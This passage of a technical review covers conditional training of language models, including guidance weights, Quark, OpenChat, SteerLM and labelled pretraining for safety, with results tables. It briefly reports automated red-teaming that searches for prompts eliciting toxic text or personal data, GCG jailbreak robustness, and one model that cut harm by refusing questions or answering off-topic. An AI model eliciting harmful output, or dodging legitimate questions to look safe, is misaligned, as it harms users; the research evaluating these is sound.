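The direction of the error follows from the token-level forecast derived earlier. The exact rule weights each token by the average of $p(c\mid x,y)^w$ over the possible endings of the response. The token rule averages $p(c\mid x,y)$ first and then raises the result to the power $w$. For weights above 1, the average of the powers is at least as large as the power of the average, and the difference is greatest when the possible endings vary most. Token-level guidance therefore undervalues an opening that may lead to either an excellent answer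 or a terrible one.

Suppose answers 1 and 4 of the example begin with "Yes", and answers 2 and 3 with "No". The reference model starts with each word half the time. Responses that start with "Yes" are approved 26% of the time, because most of them are the poor answer 4, and those that start with "No" are approved 42% of the time. With a guidance weight of 2, the exact formula gives "Yes" a probability of 46%, since guidance will also steer the rest of the response towards answer 1. The token rule leaves out this later steering and gives "Yes" a probability of only 28%. As a result, the approval rate is 61% instead of 68%, and the probability of the best answer is about the same as with no guidance, at 26% instead of 44%.

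Amin and colleagues give a more practical reason for caution, which is that high guidance weights can push a robot's movements to the extremes of their range and make its behaviour aggressive. They found it easier to get good results by choosing the advantage threshold above which an action counts as positive. For text, a developer could likewise label only the best 30% of responses to a prompt as "good". Plain conditioning would then reproduce the reference model restricted to those responses, at a divergence of exactly $\log(1/0.3)=1.20$, and would need no correction for tokens. However, each change of threshold requires relabelling the data and retraining the model.

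## Labels and numerical scores written into the prompt

The derivation above holds for any kind of feedback. If the word "good", a new symbol and the number 0.9 all mark the same responses, a perfect model learns the same distribution from each. An actual model has to learn what the condition means from a limited number of examples, and some conditions make that easier. The developer has to decide whether to write the condition in ordinary words or add a new token, how finely to divide the scores, which responses to compare with one another, and which value to request when using the model.

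### Ranking responses into quantiles

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, set out to remove unwanted behaviour, such as toxic remarks, from a language model that had already learned it. Their method repeats the same steps many times:

1. Sample a continuation of each training prompt, score it, and add it to a pool.
2. Sort the pool by score and cut it into $K$ groups of equal size (quantiles). Each quantile has its own reward token, a new symbol that the model has never seen before.
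3. Train the model to predict each continuation from its prompt and its reward token.
4. Return to the first step, now sampling from the updated model with the top quantile's token in the input.

When using the model, the developer requests the top quantile in the same way. For a continuation in quantile $k$, whose reward token is $c_k$, the loss is

$$-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,c_k)+\beta\sum_t\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,c_k,y_{<t})\big).$$

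The second term is a KL penalty that keeps the model near the original one. It compares the two models' predictions over the whole vocabulary at every position, so its gradient is exact. Both terms are cross-entropies up to a constant, and the best prediction for the next token is therefore a weighted average,

$$\frac{P(y_t\mid x,c_k,y_{<t})+\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{1+\beta},$$

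where $P$ describes the continuations in quantile $k$. With the default $\beta$ of 0.05, the original model has a weight of about 5% at each token. That adds up over a long text: the chance that all 20 tokens of a short continuation come from $P$ is $1/1.05^{20}$, or 38%. Most of the original model's tokens are harmless, however, so the cost is smaller than this figure suggests.

Lu and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 Large with five quantiles. For toxicity, they trained on 85,000 prompts from a collection that tends to draw offensive continuations, and took scores from Google's Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier. For sentiment, they used a sentiment classifier and trained one model to write positive text and another to write negative text. They compared the results with their own implementation of PPO, which also had a KL penalty.

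| Measure | GPT-2 Large | PPO | Quark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst toxicity score among 25 continuations (average) | 0.527 | 0.218 | 0.196 |
| Chance of a toxic continuation among 25 | 52.0% | 4.4% | 3.5% |
| Perplexity in the toxicity test (lower means more fluent) | 11.31 | 14.27 | 12.47 |
| Positive continuations of negative prompts, after training for positive text | 0.0% | 43.1% | 46.6% |
| Positive continuations of positive prompts, after training for negative text | 99.1% | 32.2% | 27.5% |

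Quark did better than PPO on every row, though mostly by small margins. The Perspective API supplied both the training scores and the test scores for toxicity. When people compared pairs of continuations from the main toxicity test, they judged Quark's less toxic 12% of the time and PPO's equally often. On story prompts from another dataset, they favoured Quark's 15% to 8%. The results are good evidence that Quark, the simpler method, performs about as well as PPO, but weaker evidence that it performs better.

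The third task, which had no comparison with PPO, was to stop the smallest GPT-2 from repeating itself. Lu and colleagues measured the diversity of a text by multiplying together the shares of its two-, three- and four-word sequences that were distinct. Quark raised this from 0.04 to 0.35. Unlikelihood training, which directly lowers the probability of repeated tokens, reached 0.61, and the two together reached 0.67. Repetition is unusual in that a developer can write a differentiable loss for it, which gives a method that uses the gradient an advantage over one that learns from scores alone.

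#### How many quantiles

With more quantiles, the top token represents higher-scoring responses. If the scores for a prompt follow a bell curve, the top half of the responses averages 0.80 standard deviations above the mean, the top fifth 1.40, and the top tenth 1.75. By the ceiling formula of the previous section, a model that reproduces the top of $K$ quantiles exactly has a KL divergence of $\log K$ from the reference, which is 0.69 for two quantiles, 1.61 for five and 2.30 for ten. But the model also has fewer examples from which to learn what each token means. Lu and colleagues found that additional quantiles lowered toxicity and made the text slightly less fluent.

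They also tried training on the top quantile alone, which amounts to repeated filtering. The chance of a toxic continuation fell from 3.5% to 1.4%, but perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9, and the share of distinct two-word sequences fell from 0.79 to 0.43. They suspect that the model overfitted to the few examples it saw. The result supports keeping the worse examples, but another of their tests makes it hard to interpret. When they filtered without any reward token, the chance of a toxic continuation was 14.6%. According to their description, the two filtered runs differ only in a token that is the same on every example and so carries no information. They don't explain why the results differed so much.

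#### Ranking within a prompt or across prompts

Quark sorts responses to all prompts together. Suppose one prompt draws responses with scores between 0.8 and 0.9, and another draws scores between 0.1 and 0.2. Dividing the pool in half labels every response to the first prompt "good" and every response to the second "bad". The label then shows which prompt was easier, information the prompt already contains. The chance of approval doesn't vary among responses to the same prompt, so the gain formula gives zero improvement.

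Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, ran into this problem when they applied Quark to summaries of Reddit posts. They sampled 96 summaries of each post, ranked them only against one another, and trained on two from each fifth of the ranking. They report that this change was crucial for training. It requires many more samples per prompt than Quark's original ranking, which needs only one.

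### Repeated rounds

The four-answer example shows what further rounds add. Suppose that the first round is exact, so that the model now samples from $\pi_1\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,a$, where $a(y)$ is again the chance that the rater approves answer $y$. The same rater labels a fresh batch from this model by the same standard. A second exact round multiplies by the approval chance again:

$$\pi_2(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_1(y\mid x)\,a(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,a(y)^2.$$

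The products $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,a^2$ for the four answers are 0.081, 0.072, 0.027 and 0.004. Dividing each by their total, 0.184, gives the third row of the table. For $n$ rounds, the products are $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,a^n$, again divided by their total.

| Rounds | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.265 | 0.353 | 0.265 | 0.118 | 0.54 |
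| 2 | 0.440 | 0.391 | 0.147 | 0.022 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.585 | 0.347 | 0.065 | 0.003 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.698 | 0.276 | 0.026 | 0.000 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.966 | 0.034 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.89 |

The gain in each round is still the variance of the approval chance divided by its mean, both calculated under the latest model. It shrinks from 0.20 in the first round to 0.05 in the fourth because the model gives answer 1 more and more often, which reduces the variance. Repeating the process also removes the protection against collapse that a single round provides, since the model comes closer to always giving the best answer.

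In this ideal setting, $n$ rounds have the same effect as a guidance weight of $n$. Each round needs new samples and ratings, but this approach avoids the error that comes from applying guidance one token at a time.

If a perfectly consistent rater keeps the same standard, a second round has no effect, because every $a(y)$ is 0 or 1 and squaring leaves it unchanged. Quantiles avoid this by raising the standard each round. The top fifth of a fresh batch from the first round's model corresponds to the top 4% of the reference model's responses, and the next round reaches the top 0.8%. The standard rises more slowly in Quark because it keeps its old samples. If each round adds as many samples as the first batch held, half the pool at the second ranking comes from the reference model and half from its top fifth. The best fifth of this mixture corresponds to the top 6.7% of the reference model's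 responses, since these make up 6.7% of the first half and a third of the second. After three rounds the figure is 2.9%.

Sampling from the improved model was essential. When Lu and colleagues drew every new batch from the original model instead, the chance of a toxic continuation was 18.3%, compared with 3.5% for the full method. Toxicity was also much higher when they sampled with randomly chosen reward tokens.

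Repetition can't reach responses that the model never samples. If $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is zero, so is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,a(y)^n$ for every $n$. A neural network rarely assigns a probability of exactly zero, but very small probabilities cause nearly the same problem. Suppose the rater always approves a fifth answer, but the reference model gives it only once in 10,000 samples. Even with exact training, its probability after four rounds would be about 0.1%. With 100 samples per prompt, there is a 99% chance that the first batch doesn't include it, which leaves no rating of it to learn from. The model may still become more likely to produce it if it resembles other answers that earned good labels, but that depends on how the network generalises. Policy gradients have the same limit, as Clay and colleagues' film-quotation task showed. Adding responses from elsewhere is one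 way round it, and Quark's pool can start with text from any source.

### Words in place of reward tokens

The model has to learn what a new reward token means entirely from the labelled examples, whereas it already has many associations with the word "toxic" from pretraining. Abadal Lloret and colleagues tested whether this matters by giving Quark's five quantiles names, from "very toxic" to "nontoxic", and otherwise following its set-up. The chance of a toxic continuation was 0.4%, compared with 1.8% for Quark's reward tokens. However, they compared their model with the one Lu and colleagues had released, rather than training both. They rescored the released model's output because the Perspective API had since changed, but differences between the two training runs may account for some of the gap.

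For the Reddit summaries, the worded version and the reward-token version both used a 6-billion-parameter model. The worded version, whose labels ran from "Horrible" to "Excellent", learned faster and ended with a slightly higher score from the reward model (3.58 against 3.52). The difference was larger when GPT-4 compared each version's summaries with those of the same PPO-trained model. GPT-4 chose the worded version's summaries 50% of the time and the reward-token version's 36% of the time.

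Their dialogue experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of the label's form. GPT-3.5 sorted responses into four categories, and the researchers wrote each category as either words or numbers, such as "Harmless and very helpful" or "harmful:0,helpful:2". The worded labels raised the number of responses in the best category by 49% and halved the number of harmful ones. The numerical labels did not raise the share of either helpful category above its starting level, and the model trained on them became less harmful partly by refusing questions or giving unrelated answers. A plausible reason is that "helpful:2" does not indicate that 2 is the top of the scale. The researchers adapted the numerical version themselves from SteerLM, a method described below, and tried it on only one model, which had 2.8 billion parameters. A larger model with more labelled data might well learn what the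 digits mean.

Reward tokens have the practical advantage that each has its own row of weights in the model. Lu and colleagues suggest erasing the rows for the worst quantiles before release, so that users can't request those quantiles.

### Labels that come with the data

Some datasets already contain a rough indication of quality. In *OpenChat*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on about 70,000 conversations shared by ChatGPT users. GPT-4 had written the replies in about 6,000 of them, and the weaker GPT-3.5 had written the rest. During training, the researchers put "GPT4" or "GPT3" in front of each speaker's name to show which model had written the replies, without judging the replies individually. After training, they always used the "GPT4" label.

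They also gave the GPT-3.5 conversations a tenth of the weight in the loss. Reweighting the conditions doesn't change the optimum, but it makes an imperfect model fit one label's conversations better at the expense of the other's. With 64,000 conversations at a weight of 0.1 and 6,000 at a weight of 1, the two sources contribute about equally to the loss.

Models trained with and without each component had the following average win rates against older OpenAI models over three tests in which language models judged the answers.

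| Training data | Source label | Weights | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | No | No | 52.7% |
| All conversations | No | Yes | 60.5% |
| GPT-4 conversations only | No | No | 64.5% |
| All conversations | Yes | No | 74.0% |
| All conversations | Yes | Yes | 77.3% |

Comparing the third and fourth rows is one of the more direct ways to test whether weaker examples are worth keeping. Plain conditional training beat filtering by 9.5 points. Most of the difference comes from MT-bench, a test with follow-up questions, where conditional training scored 52.8% and filtering 33.4%. On Vicuna-bench, filtering scored higher, 84.4% to 80.0%. Filtering kept fewer than a tenth of the conversations, so the result may not carry over to datasets with plenty of good examples.

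GPT-4 judged all three tests and might have favoured a model that imitates its style. Wang and colleagues repeated one of them, AlpacaEval, with GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 as judges, and their finished model still outranked every other open model of its size. They did not report a similar check for the comparison with filtering.

The label's position also mattered. Repeating it throughout the conversation worked well, whether before every turn or only before the assistant's turns. Stating it once at the start worked much worse. The researchers suggest this may be because early instructions tend to influence language models less as a conversation grows.

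Computer programs can be labelled more exactly. Shypula, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits*, collected about 78,000 pairs of C++ programs, each a slow solution to a competition problem and a faster one by the same programmer. They measured running times in a processor simulator, because ordinary timing is so noisy that two identical programs can appear to differ. They tagged each faster program by its rank among all solutions to the same problem: "10/10" for the fastest tenth, "9/10" for the next, and so on. The tag therefore compares programs only within a problem, as the modified version of Quark did for summaries, so "10/10" is a sensible request even when no large improvement is possible.

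The table gives the results for CodeLlama 13B. The filtered dataset holds the 4,085 pairs with the largest speed-ups, with at most four per problem. A program that fails its tests counts as a speed-up of 1, since the user can keep the original.

| Training data | Speed-up, best of 8 | Correct, best of 8 | Speed-up, one sample | Correct, one sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 2.71× | 75.5% | 1.52× | 55.4% |
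| Filtered pairs | 3.43× | 85.1% | 1.43× | 70.6% |
| All pairs with tags | 5.65× | 71.0% | 2.95× | 38.6% |

The tags more than doubled the speed-up from the same data, to an average of 5.65×, well above the 3.66× that the human programmers in the test set achieved. But when the model wrote only one program, the program was wrong 61% of the time, compared with 45% after training without tags. Every program in the training data had passed its tests, so the tags indicated only speed, not correctness. The most drastic rewrites are probably also the easiest to get wrong. Developers with a good test suite can generate eight programs and discard the broken ones, as Shypula and colleagues did, but the filtered model may be the better choice for developers without one.

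### Written numbers and several attributes

With a single score, the developer must decide in advance how much weight to give each quality. SteerLM, which Dong and colleagues introduced in 2023, leaves that decision to the user by giving the model a separate number for each attribute, such as helpfulness or verbosity. *HelpSteer* (2023), which presents a dataset for the method, describes using SteerLM with Llama 2. The developers train a 13-billion-parameter predictor on human ratings and use it to label a collection of prompts and responses for nine attributes, each on a scale from 0 to 4. They then fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model to produce each response given its prompt and a written list of attribute values. Users set the values they want, so they can ask for shorter or longer answers without retraining the model.

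A written number reaches the model as one or more tokens, and the model has to learn the order of the values. Llama 2's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, while GPT-2's has whole tokens for many common numbers. Close values can look different and distant values can look alike. For example, 0.9 and 1.0 share no digit in the same position, while "1/10" and "10/10", at opposite ends of the scale, start with the same digit. SteerLM uses a simpler scale with one digit per value. Controlled comparisons of number formats for this purpose are hard to find, so it is unclear how much the choice matters.

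The number of possible requests is a bigger problem. Nine attributes with five values each give $5^9$ combinations, or nearly two million. Most will never appear in the training data, so the developer has to rely on the model to combine what it learned about each attribute separately.

*HelpSteer2* (2024) notes that the original method doesn't explicitly make responses match the requested values, and describes a second version that adds another training stage. This stage uses the attribute predictor to get the probability $P(a\mid x,y)$ of attribute values $a$ for any response $y$, which a human rater couldn't supply. Bayes' rule then gives the ideal distribution of responses for a request, as in the previous section. The developers sample several responses from the first SteerLM model and train the new model to reduce its KL divergence from this ideal distribution.

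In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) take scores from several reward models, rescale each model's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and write them after the prompt to one decimal place. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 4% of responses score 0.0, 0.5% score 2.0 and only 44 in 100,000 score 3.0. A written number can express finer distinctions than a quantile, but the model must generalise from neighbouring values to use them.

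Responses that score high on two conflicting objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, are rarer still. To produce more of them, Yang and colleagues ask the partly trained model for the maximum score on every objective except one, and a random score on that one. They score the responses and keep those that reach a threshold, such as the 70th percentile, on at least one objective. They keep these even if they are poor on another objective, because the aim is to cover the range of possible trade-offs. They then train on the remaining responses and on original examples that pass the same filter.

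The method needs only one model for all preferences. Standard multi-objective reinforcement learning adds up the scores with fixed weights and trains a separate model for each set of weights. Yang and colleagues report better trade-offs than this baseline on dialogue and summarisation, with about 10% of its GPU hours. That saving comes from covering many preferences with one model, so conditional training may not use ten times fewer GPU hours when the developer wants only one preference.

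### Choosing the requested value

With ranked labels, the developer requests the top one. With several numerical scores, a user's priorities have to be converted into a requested value for each score, and the obvious linear conversion works badly. Suppose two scores both range from −3 to 3 and a user cares equally about them, giving each a preference of 0.5. A linear conversion requests the midpoint of each scale, 0, which for normalised scores means an average response.

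Yang and colleagues derive a family of better conversions from an optimisation problem. The simplest, for $N$ objectives with preferences $w_i$ that sum to 1, requests

$$R_i=\begin{cases}r_i^{\max} & \text{if } w_i\ge 1/N,\\[2pt] N w_i\,(r_i^{\max}-r_i^{\min})+r_i^{\min} & \text{if } w_i<1/N.\end{cases}$$

For the user with equal preferences, the requested score is now 3 on both scales. With preferences of 0.7 and 0.3, the formula gives requested scores of 3.0 and 0.6, whereas the linear conversion gives 1.2 and −1.2. The formula goes below the maximum only on objectives that matter less than average to the user. It assumes that the score the model achieves rises with the score requested. Yang and colleagues observed this for a single reward, but a request for the maximum on every scale can still describe a response unlike any training example.

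### Designs in recent use

Recent work has used both simple labels and lists of attributes. In robotics, Amin and colleagues (2025) and *ROVE* (2026) use only two labels, which leaves plenty of examples for each. For text, *Steerable by Design* (2026) uses SteerLM's format as a baseline. It fine-tunes a 2.8-billion-parameter model on 361,018 conversations with a list of attributes and levels before each question, and compares it with a model that starts learning from conditions during pretraining.

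## Score labels from the start of pretraining

Most of the methods so far add feedback after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict a large collection of text. By then the model has learned to imitate everything in the collection, including insults, private addresses and untidy code. A developer could instead rate the text in the collection and train on it with labels from the start. The human-written text then takes the place of the reference model's output, and the ideal result is the distribution of text that would have earned the label "good".

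That ideal is the same whether the labels appear from the first token or only near the end. Any advantage of starting early must therefore come from how a network learns in practice, for instance if learned habits are hard to undo.

### The 2023 experiments

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues ran the first thorough test. They trained models with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens. In each of three tasks, a program rated the text.

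| Task | Training text | Rater | A segment is "good" if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding toxicity | The Pile, a public text collection | Detoxify, a classifier of toxic comments | its toxicity probability is below about 0.0006 |
| Avoiding personal information | The Pile | Scrubadub, a detector of names, addresses, phone numbers and the like | the detector finds nothing |
| Following Python's style guide, PEP 8 | Code from GitHub | pycodestyle, a style checker | the line has no violations |

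The researchers split each document into sentences, or into lines for code, and put one of two new tokens, "good" or "bad", before each segment. This worked much better than labelling the whole document once, as CTRL did with its control codes. They left 1% of the segments unlabelled to keep the model familiar with ordinary text. The loss covered the labels as well as the text, so the model also learned to predict whether the next segment would be good.

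To sample from the model, they put "good" at the start and set the probability of "bad" to zero. For prose they also blocked further "good" tokens, so only the first sentence had a label, unlike in training. For code they let the model generate "good" before each line and deleted the labels afterwards.

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* compared conditional training with ordinary pretraining and with four other uses of the same scores: filtering, reward-weighted regression, advantage-weighted regression (which first subtracts a learned estimate of the expected reward) and unlikelihood training (which lowers the probability of the tokens in bad segments). One of its authors explained in a LessWrong discussion that filtering kept the best 25% of documents, so the model trained on each one about four times. Filtering used scores for whole documents while conditional training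 used scores for sentences, so comparing these two methods doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the bad examples.

#### Scores and capabilities

In the main test, each model generated 4,096 samples without a prompt, and the rater that had labelled the training text scored them. Mean toxicity was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training, a thirteenfold reduction. Toxicity was still falling at the end of training with both conditional training and filtering.

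As a rough measure of capability, Korbak and colleagues estimated the KL divergence between each model and the much larger GPT-3, or, for code, Codex, a relative of GPT-3 trained to program. Conditional training was the only method that no other method beat on both score and capability in any task. Filtering scored better on Python style, but it lost the most capability of any method on both the style and personal information tasks. The two weighted regressions improved the scores only slightly and reduced capability considerably.

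They then fine-tuned the prose models on eight language-understanding tasks from GLUE, a standard benchmark.

| Pretraining method | GLUE average, toxicity models | GLUE average, personal-information models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 58.2 | 70.1 |

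Conditional training reduced performance very little on either set, and it slightly exceeded ordinary pretraining on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. But on HumanEval, a programming benchmark that runs the model's programs against tests, every method that used feedback did worse than ordinary pretraining when the model had ten attempts per problem. With a hundred attempts, only filtering caught up with ordinary pretraining. Filtering and both weighted regressions matched or beat conditional training on this benchmark. A label for tidy formatting has little to do with whether a program works, so there was no particular reason to expect a gain.

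#### Red-teaming

Unprompted samples show how a model behaves when nobody is trying to provoke it. Korbak and colleagues also used InstructGPT to search for prompts that would bring out the bad behaviour. In each round, they gave InstructGPT four earlier prompts, favouring those that had worked best, and it wrote 20 new ones. They repeated this ten-round search ten times for each model.

On toxicity and personal information, the conditional model's average response score stayed up to ten times lower than the ordinary model's. Unlikelihood training was by far the most robust method on toxicity but the least robust on personal information. No method was safe, because the scores kept rising from round to round and showed no sign of levelling off by the tenth.

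Protection against the most effective single prompts was uneven. The best prompt against each model drew responses with an average toxicity of 0.96 from the ordinary model, 0.16 from the conditional model and 0.008 from the model trained with unlikelihood. On personal information, the conditional model did worse than the ordinary one. A list of email addresses drew a score of 0.058 from the conditional model, while the worst prompt listed for the ordinary model drew 0.036. These are individual examples, not averages, but they fit the theory, since another address is so likely after a row of them that a "good" label many tokens earlier may do little to prevent it.

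#### Adding the labels late

The most influential part of the paper compares using labels throughout pretraining with adding them later. Korbak and colleagues took ordinary models that had seen 50% or 90% of the training tokens and trained them with feedback on the rest. For personal information, the conditional model trained with labels throughout scored 0.0013. Starting feedback at 50%, with 1.6 billion tokens left, gave 0.0018, and starting at 90% gave 0.0023.

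The paper gives three different lengths for that shorter stage: 300 million tokens in the description of the set-up, 330 million in two figure captions, and 3.3 billion in the results. The last can't be right, since it is the entire training budget. The most likely figure is 330 million, because a tenth of 3.32 billion is 332 million. The paper also describes early labelling as "two to three times more effective" than the short stage, but the scores it quotes differ by a factor of 1.8.

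Red-teaming widened the gap between labelling throughout and labelling late. On personal information, it took ten rounds of attack to bring the model trained with labels throughout to the score that a late-labelled model had after one round.

Timing may not explain all of this, for two reasons. The model with early labels saw twice as many labelled tokens as one late model and ten times as many as the other, and the researchers link alignment to the amount of feedback. The late models also had to learn two new tokens, and performance dropped noticeably for the first 100 million tokens after the change, almost a third of the shorter stage. However, even the shorter stage took 10% of the training budget, far more than fine-tuning usually does.

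The paper also does not show that conditional training beats reinforcement learning. Its late-stage comparison covered only the five methods that train on existing text. Korbak and colleagues say in a footnote that they also tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but left out those runs because the results were not competitive with supervised fine-tuning. A poor result from a 124-million-parameter model might reflect the method, the model's size or the tuning, and readers can't tell which without seeing the runs.

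### Labels in larger models

Google's PaLM 2 (2023) is the best-known large model whose pretraining text included toxicity labels. Korbak and colleagues cite it as follow-up work that obtained good results with control tokens on only a fraction of the data. The documentation for *Dolma* (2024), an open training corpus, notes that Google identified toxic text with the Perspective API but didn't give the threshold, the unit of text or enough detail about the tokens for anyone to reproduce the method. PaLM 2 shows that a large developer found such labels practical, but not how much of their benefit came from using them from the start of pretraining.

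Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues at NVIDIA published a fuller account, *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023), in the same month as Korbak's paper. They trained models with 357 million to 8.3 billion parameters on up to 150 million samples of 2,000 tokens each, or about 300 billion tokens, 90 times as many as Korbak used. They placed a sentence such as "This is a non-toxic post" before most samples with a toxicity score below 0.1, and a matching sentence that marked the sample as toxic before most of those at 0.5 or above. About 65% of the samples had no label.

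At 8.3 billion parameters, a model trained with labels and asked for non-toxic text was 69.5% less likely than an ordinarily pretrained model to produce at least one toxic continuation in 25. Filtering, which replaced the toxic samples with harmless ones, reduced that likelihood by 19.6%. Across the four smaller configurations, the reductions averaged 61% with labels and 17% with filtering, so the advantage of labels did not shrink with size. Scores on ordinary language benchmarks changed by less than 1%. Without the request in the prompt, the labelled models were only modestly less toxic than the ordinary ones.

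The same paper has one of the few direct comparisons of number formats. In a 357-million-parameter model, writing "toxicity: 0.1" before half of the clearly harmless samples and "toxicity: 0.5" before 90% of the toxic ones cut the chance of a toxic continuation by 36%. Writing each labelled sample's own score to two decimal places cut it by only 7%. Splitting the data among many values seems to have left too few examples of each.

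Prabhumoye and colleagues compared their labelled pretraining, which reduced the chance of toxicity by 60%, with another team's method, which reduced it by 38% by fine-tuning a model of the same size on harmless text. They did not test adding their labels late, and the other team's method used no labels, so the difference doesn't measure the value of labelling early.

Labels at this stage can also describe a text without judging it. LAION's *Conditional Pretraining of Large Language Models* proposes adding descriptive tags before each text in very large datasets, which is CTRL's idea on a larger scale. LAION, a non-profit group that publishes open datasets, also wanted to develop reward models to check how well the output matches the tags. Such tags let users control subject and style, but they improve the text only if they correlate with quality, as the name of a careful publication might.

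### Tags that mark harmful text

In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on data in which they had inserted a harmfulness tag at a random 5% of token positions in unsafe text and left safe text untagged. Because the tag can come after the words it describes, the model learns to predict the tag from the text as well as the text from the tag.

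When generating text, the developer uses a search procedure called SafeBeam instead of requesting a condition. SafeBeam extends several candidate responses in parallel and, at each step, checks the probability the model assigns to the harmfulness tag coming next. It discards the half of the candidates with the highest tag probability and keeps the most fluent of the rest. Conditional training implicitly makes a similar forecast at every token and scales each token's probability by its effect on that forecast. SafeBeam is a cruder version that cuts off the worst continuations instead.

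The tags were one part of a larger recipe. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests after instruction tuning and then fine-tuning on school mathematics, which tends to weaken safety training. Each row from the third onwards adds to the recipe in the row above it.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unmodified web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
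| Safest text plus rewritten versions of milder unsafe text | 33.6% |
| Plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| Plus educational texts on why the content is harmful | 20.0% |
| Plus harmfulness tags, with SafeBeam | about 8% |

The second row agrees with Korbak's case against filtering, since a model that had never met unsafe text handled harmful requests worse.

Maini and colleagues then compared tags in pretraining with tags only in instruction tuning. The success rate was about 8% with early tags and about 30% with late tags, and they conclude that early tagging is critical. However, the 8% matches the result of the full recipe, while the late-tag model had ordinary pretraining, so part of the gap comes from the rewritten texts, refusals and educational material. Compared with the nearest model without tags, early tags with SafeBeam lowered the rate from 20% to 8%, and late tags lowered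 it from 39% to 30%. Early tagging still looks better, especially in relative terms, but by much less than the gap between 8% and 30% suggests.

### Whether an early start still matters at scale

Labelled pretraining kept its advantage over ordinary pretraining in every larger test described above. The benefit of adding labels early rather than late is much less certain, because none of the larger studies varies only the timing of the labels.

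Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) came closest in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They reused the *Safety Pretraining* recipe and model size with a budget of 600 billion tokens. Some models had the full set of interventions from the start. Others first trained on safe text alone, with the interventions added after 20% or 60% of the tokens, or never.

With SafeBeam, starting the tags at 0% of pretraining usually gave the safest model, including after fine-tuning on mathematics. With ordinary sampling, models that started at 20% or 60% were often safer, and 20% was best after the mathematics fine-tuning. Starting at 20% or 60% also protected best against GCG, an automated search for a string of characters that makes a model comply, even though that test used SafeBeam. Sam and colleagues suggest that SafeBeam needs a well-calibrated link between the tag and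 harmful text, which longer exposure provides. Consistent with this, a simple classifier separated safe from unsafe text more cleanly in the internal activations of models that had seen tags from the start.

Later starts also meant fewer tokens of safety data, though the researchers point out that safety didn't rise steadily with the amount. Even the 60% start left 240 billion tokens, far more than a brief fine-tuning stage would use. The experiment is therefore evidence against the idea that starting earlier is always better, but it doesn't show that developers can leave safety to the end.

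*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) goes further in that direction. It changes the mix of documents rather than adding labels, by including more text in which AI systems behave well. The benefits survived later fine-tuning, but changing only the final 10% of base training produced most of them. Korbak's shorter late stage, which did worst, also covered 10% of training.

The largest tests use labels to improve ability instead of safety. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate documents for qualities such as expertise and accuracy, then put one of five worded labels, from "low" to "high", before each document. They labelled only the mathematics and code, about 15% of the data. When they trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model from scratch on about 106 billion tokens, the labels raised the average over eight benchmarks by 5.6 points, from 43.1 to 48.7.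 When they trained on the same mixture after 95 billion tokens of ordinary pretraining, the labels raised it by 6.3 points, from 46.8 to 53.1. Adding the labels later didn't reduce the gain, but this isn't a controlled test of timing because the second model saw nearly twice as much text in total.

They also continued training a 12-billion-parameter model that had already seen 12 or 18 trillion ordinary tokens. The additional stage had at most about 34 billion tokens, or 0.2% of the longer run, so the experiment tests adding labels late to an already extensively trained model, not using them throughout pretraining.

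| Benchmark | 12T: before | 12T: ordinary text | 12T: with labels | 18T: before | 18T: ordinary text | 18T: with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 82.9 | 77.9 | 84.2 | 92.1 | 78.3 | 87.5 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 56.7 | 60.0 | 66.9 | 77.6 | 66.1 | 69.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 43.8 | 55.2 | 65.8 | 59.0 | 59.7 | 70.0 |
| MBPP (programming) | 49.1 | 62.0 | 64.5 | 59.6 | 60.0 | 55.3 |

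Continued training with labels outperformed ordinary continued training in seven of the eight comparisons, and by about ten points on HumanEval from both starting points. But the additional mathematics data made the 18-trillion-token model worse at mathematics, and the labels only reduced the decline.

The gains were smaller when Cui and colleagues used labels in supervised fine-tuning, averaging between 0.8 and 1.7 points for three datasets. They attributed this to earlier data selection, which had left little difference in quality to label. If so, weak results from late labels may be due more to the text available at that stage than to the model's inability to learn from them.

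## Critiques in words as the condition

Raters usually have reasons for their scores, but the scores don't record them. Luo and colleagues give the example of two responses that might both score 0.8, one correct but redundant and the other compact but full of typing errors. They add that much real feedback is mixed or uncertain, which makes any conversion to a number arbitrary. Scores are also hard to compare across tasks, because praise is easier to earn on a simple sum than on a difficult programming task.

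The posterior derived earlier shows what the score loses. Suppose a developer converts every critique $c$ into a score $s$. By the rules of probability,

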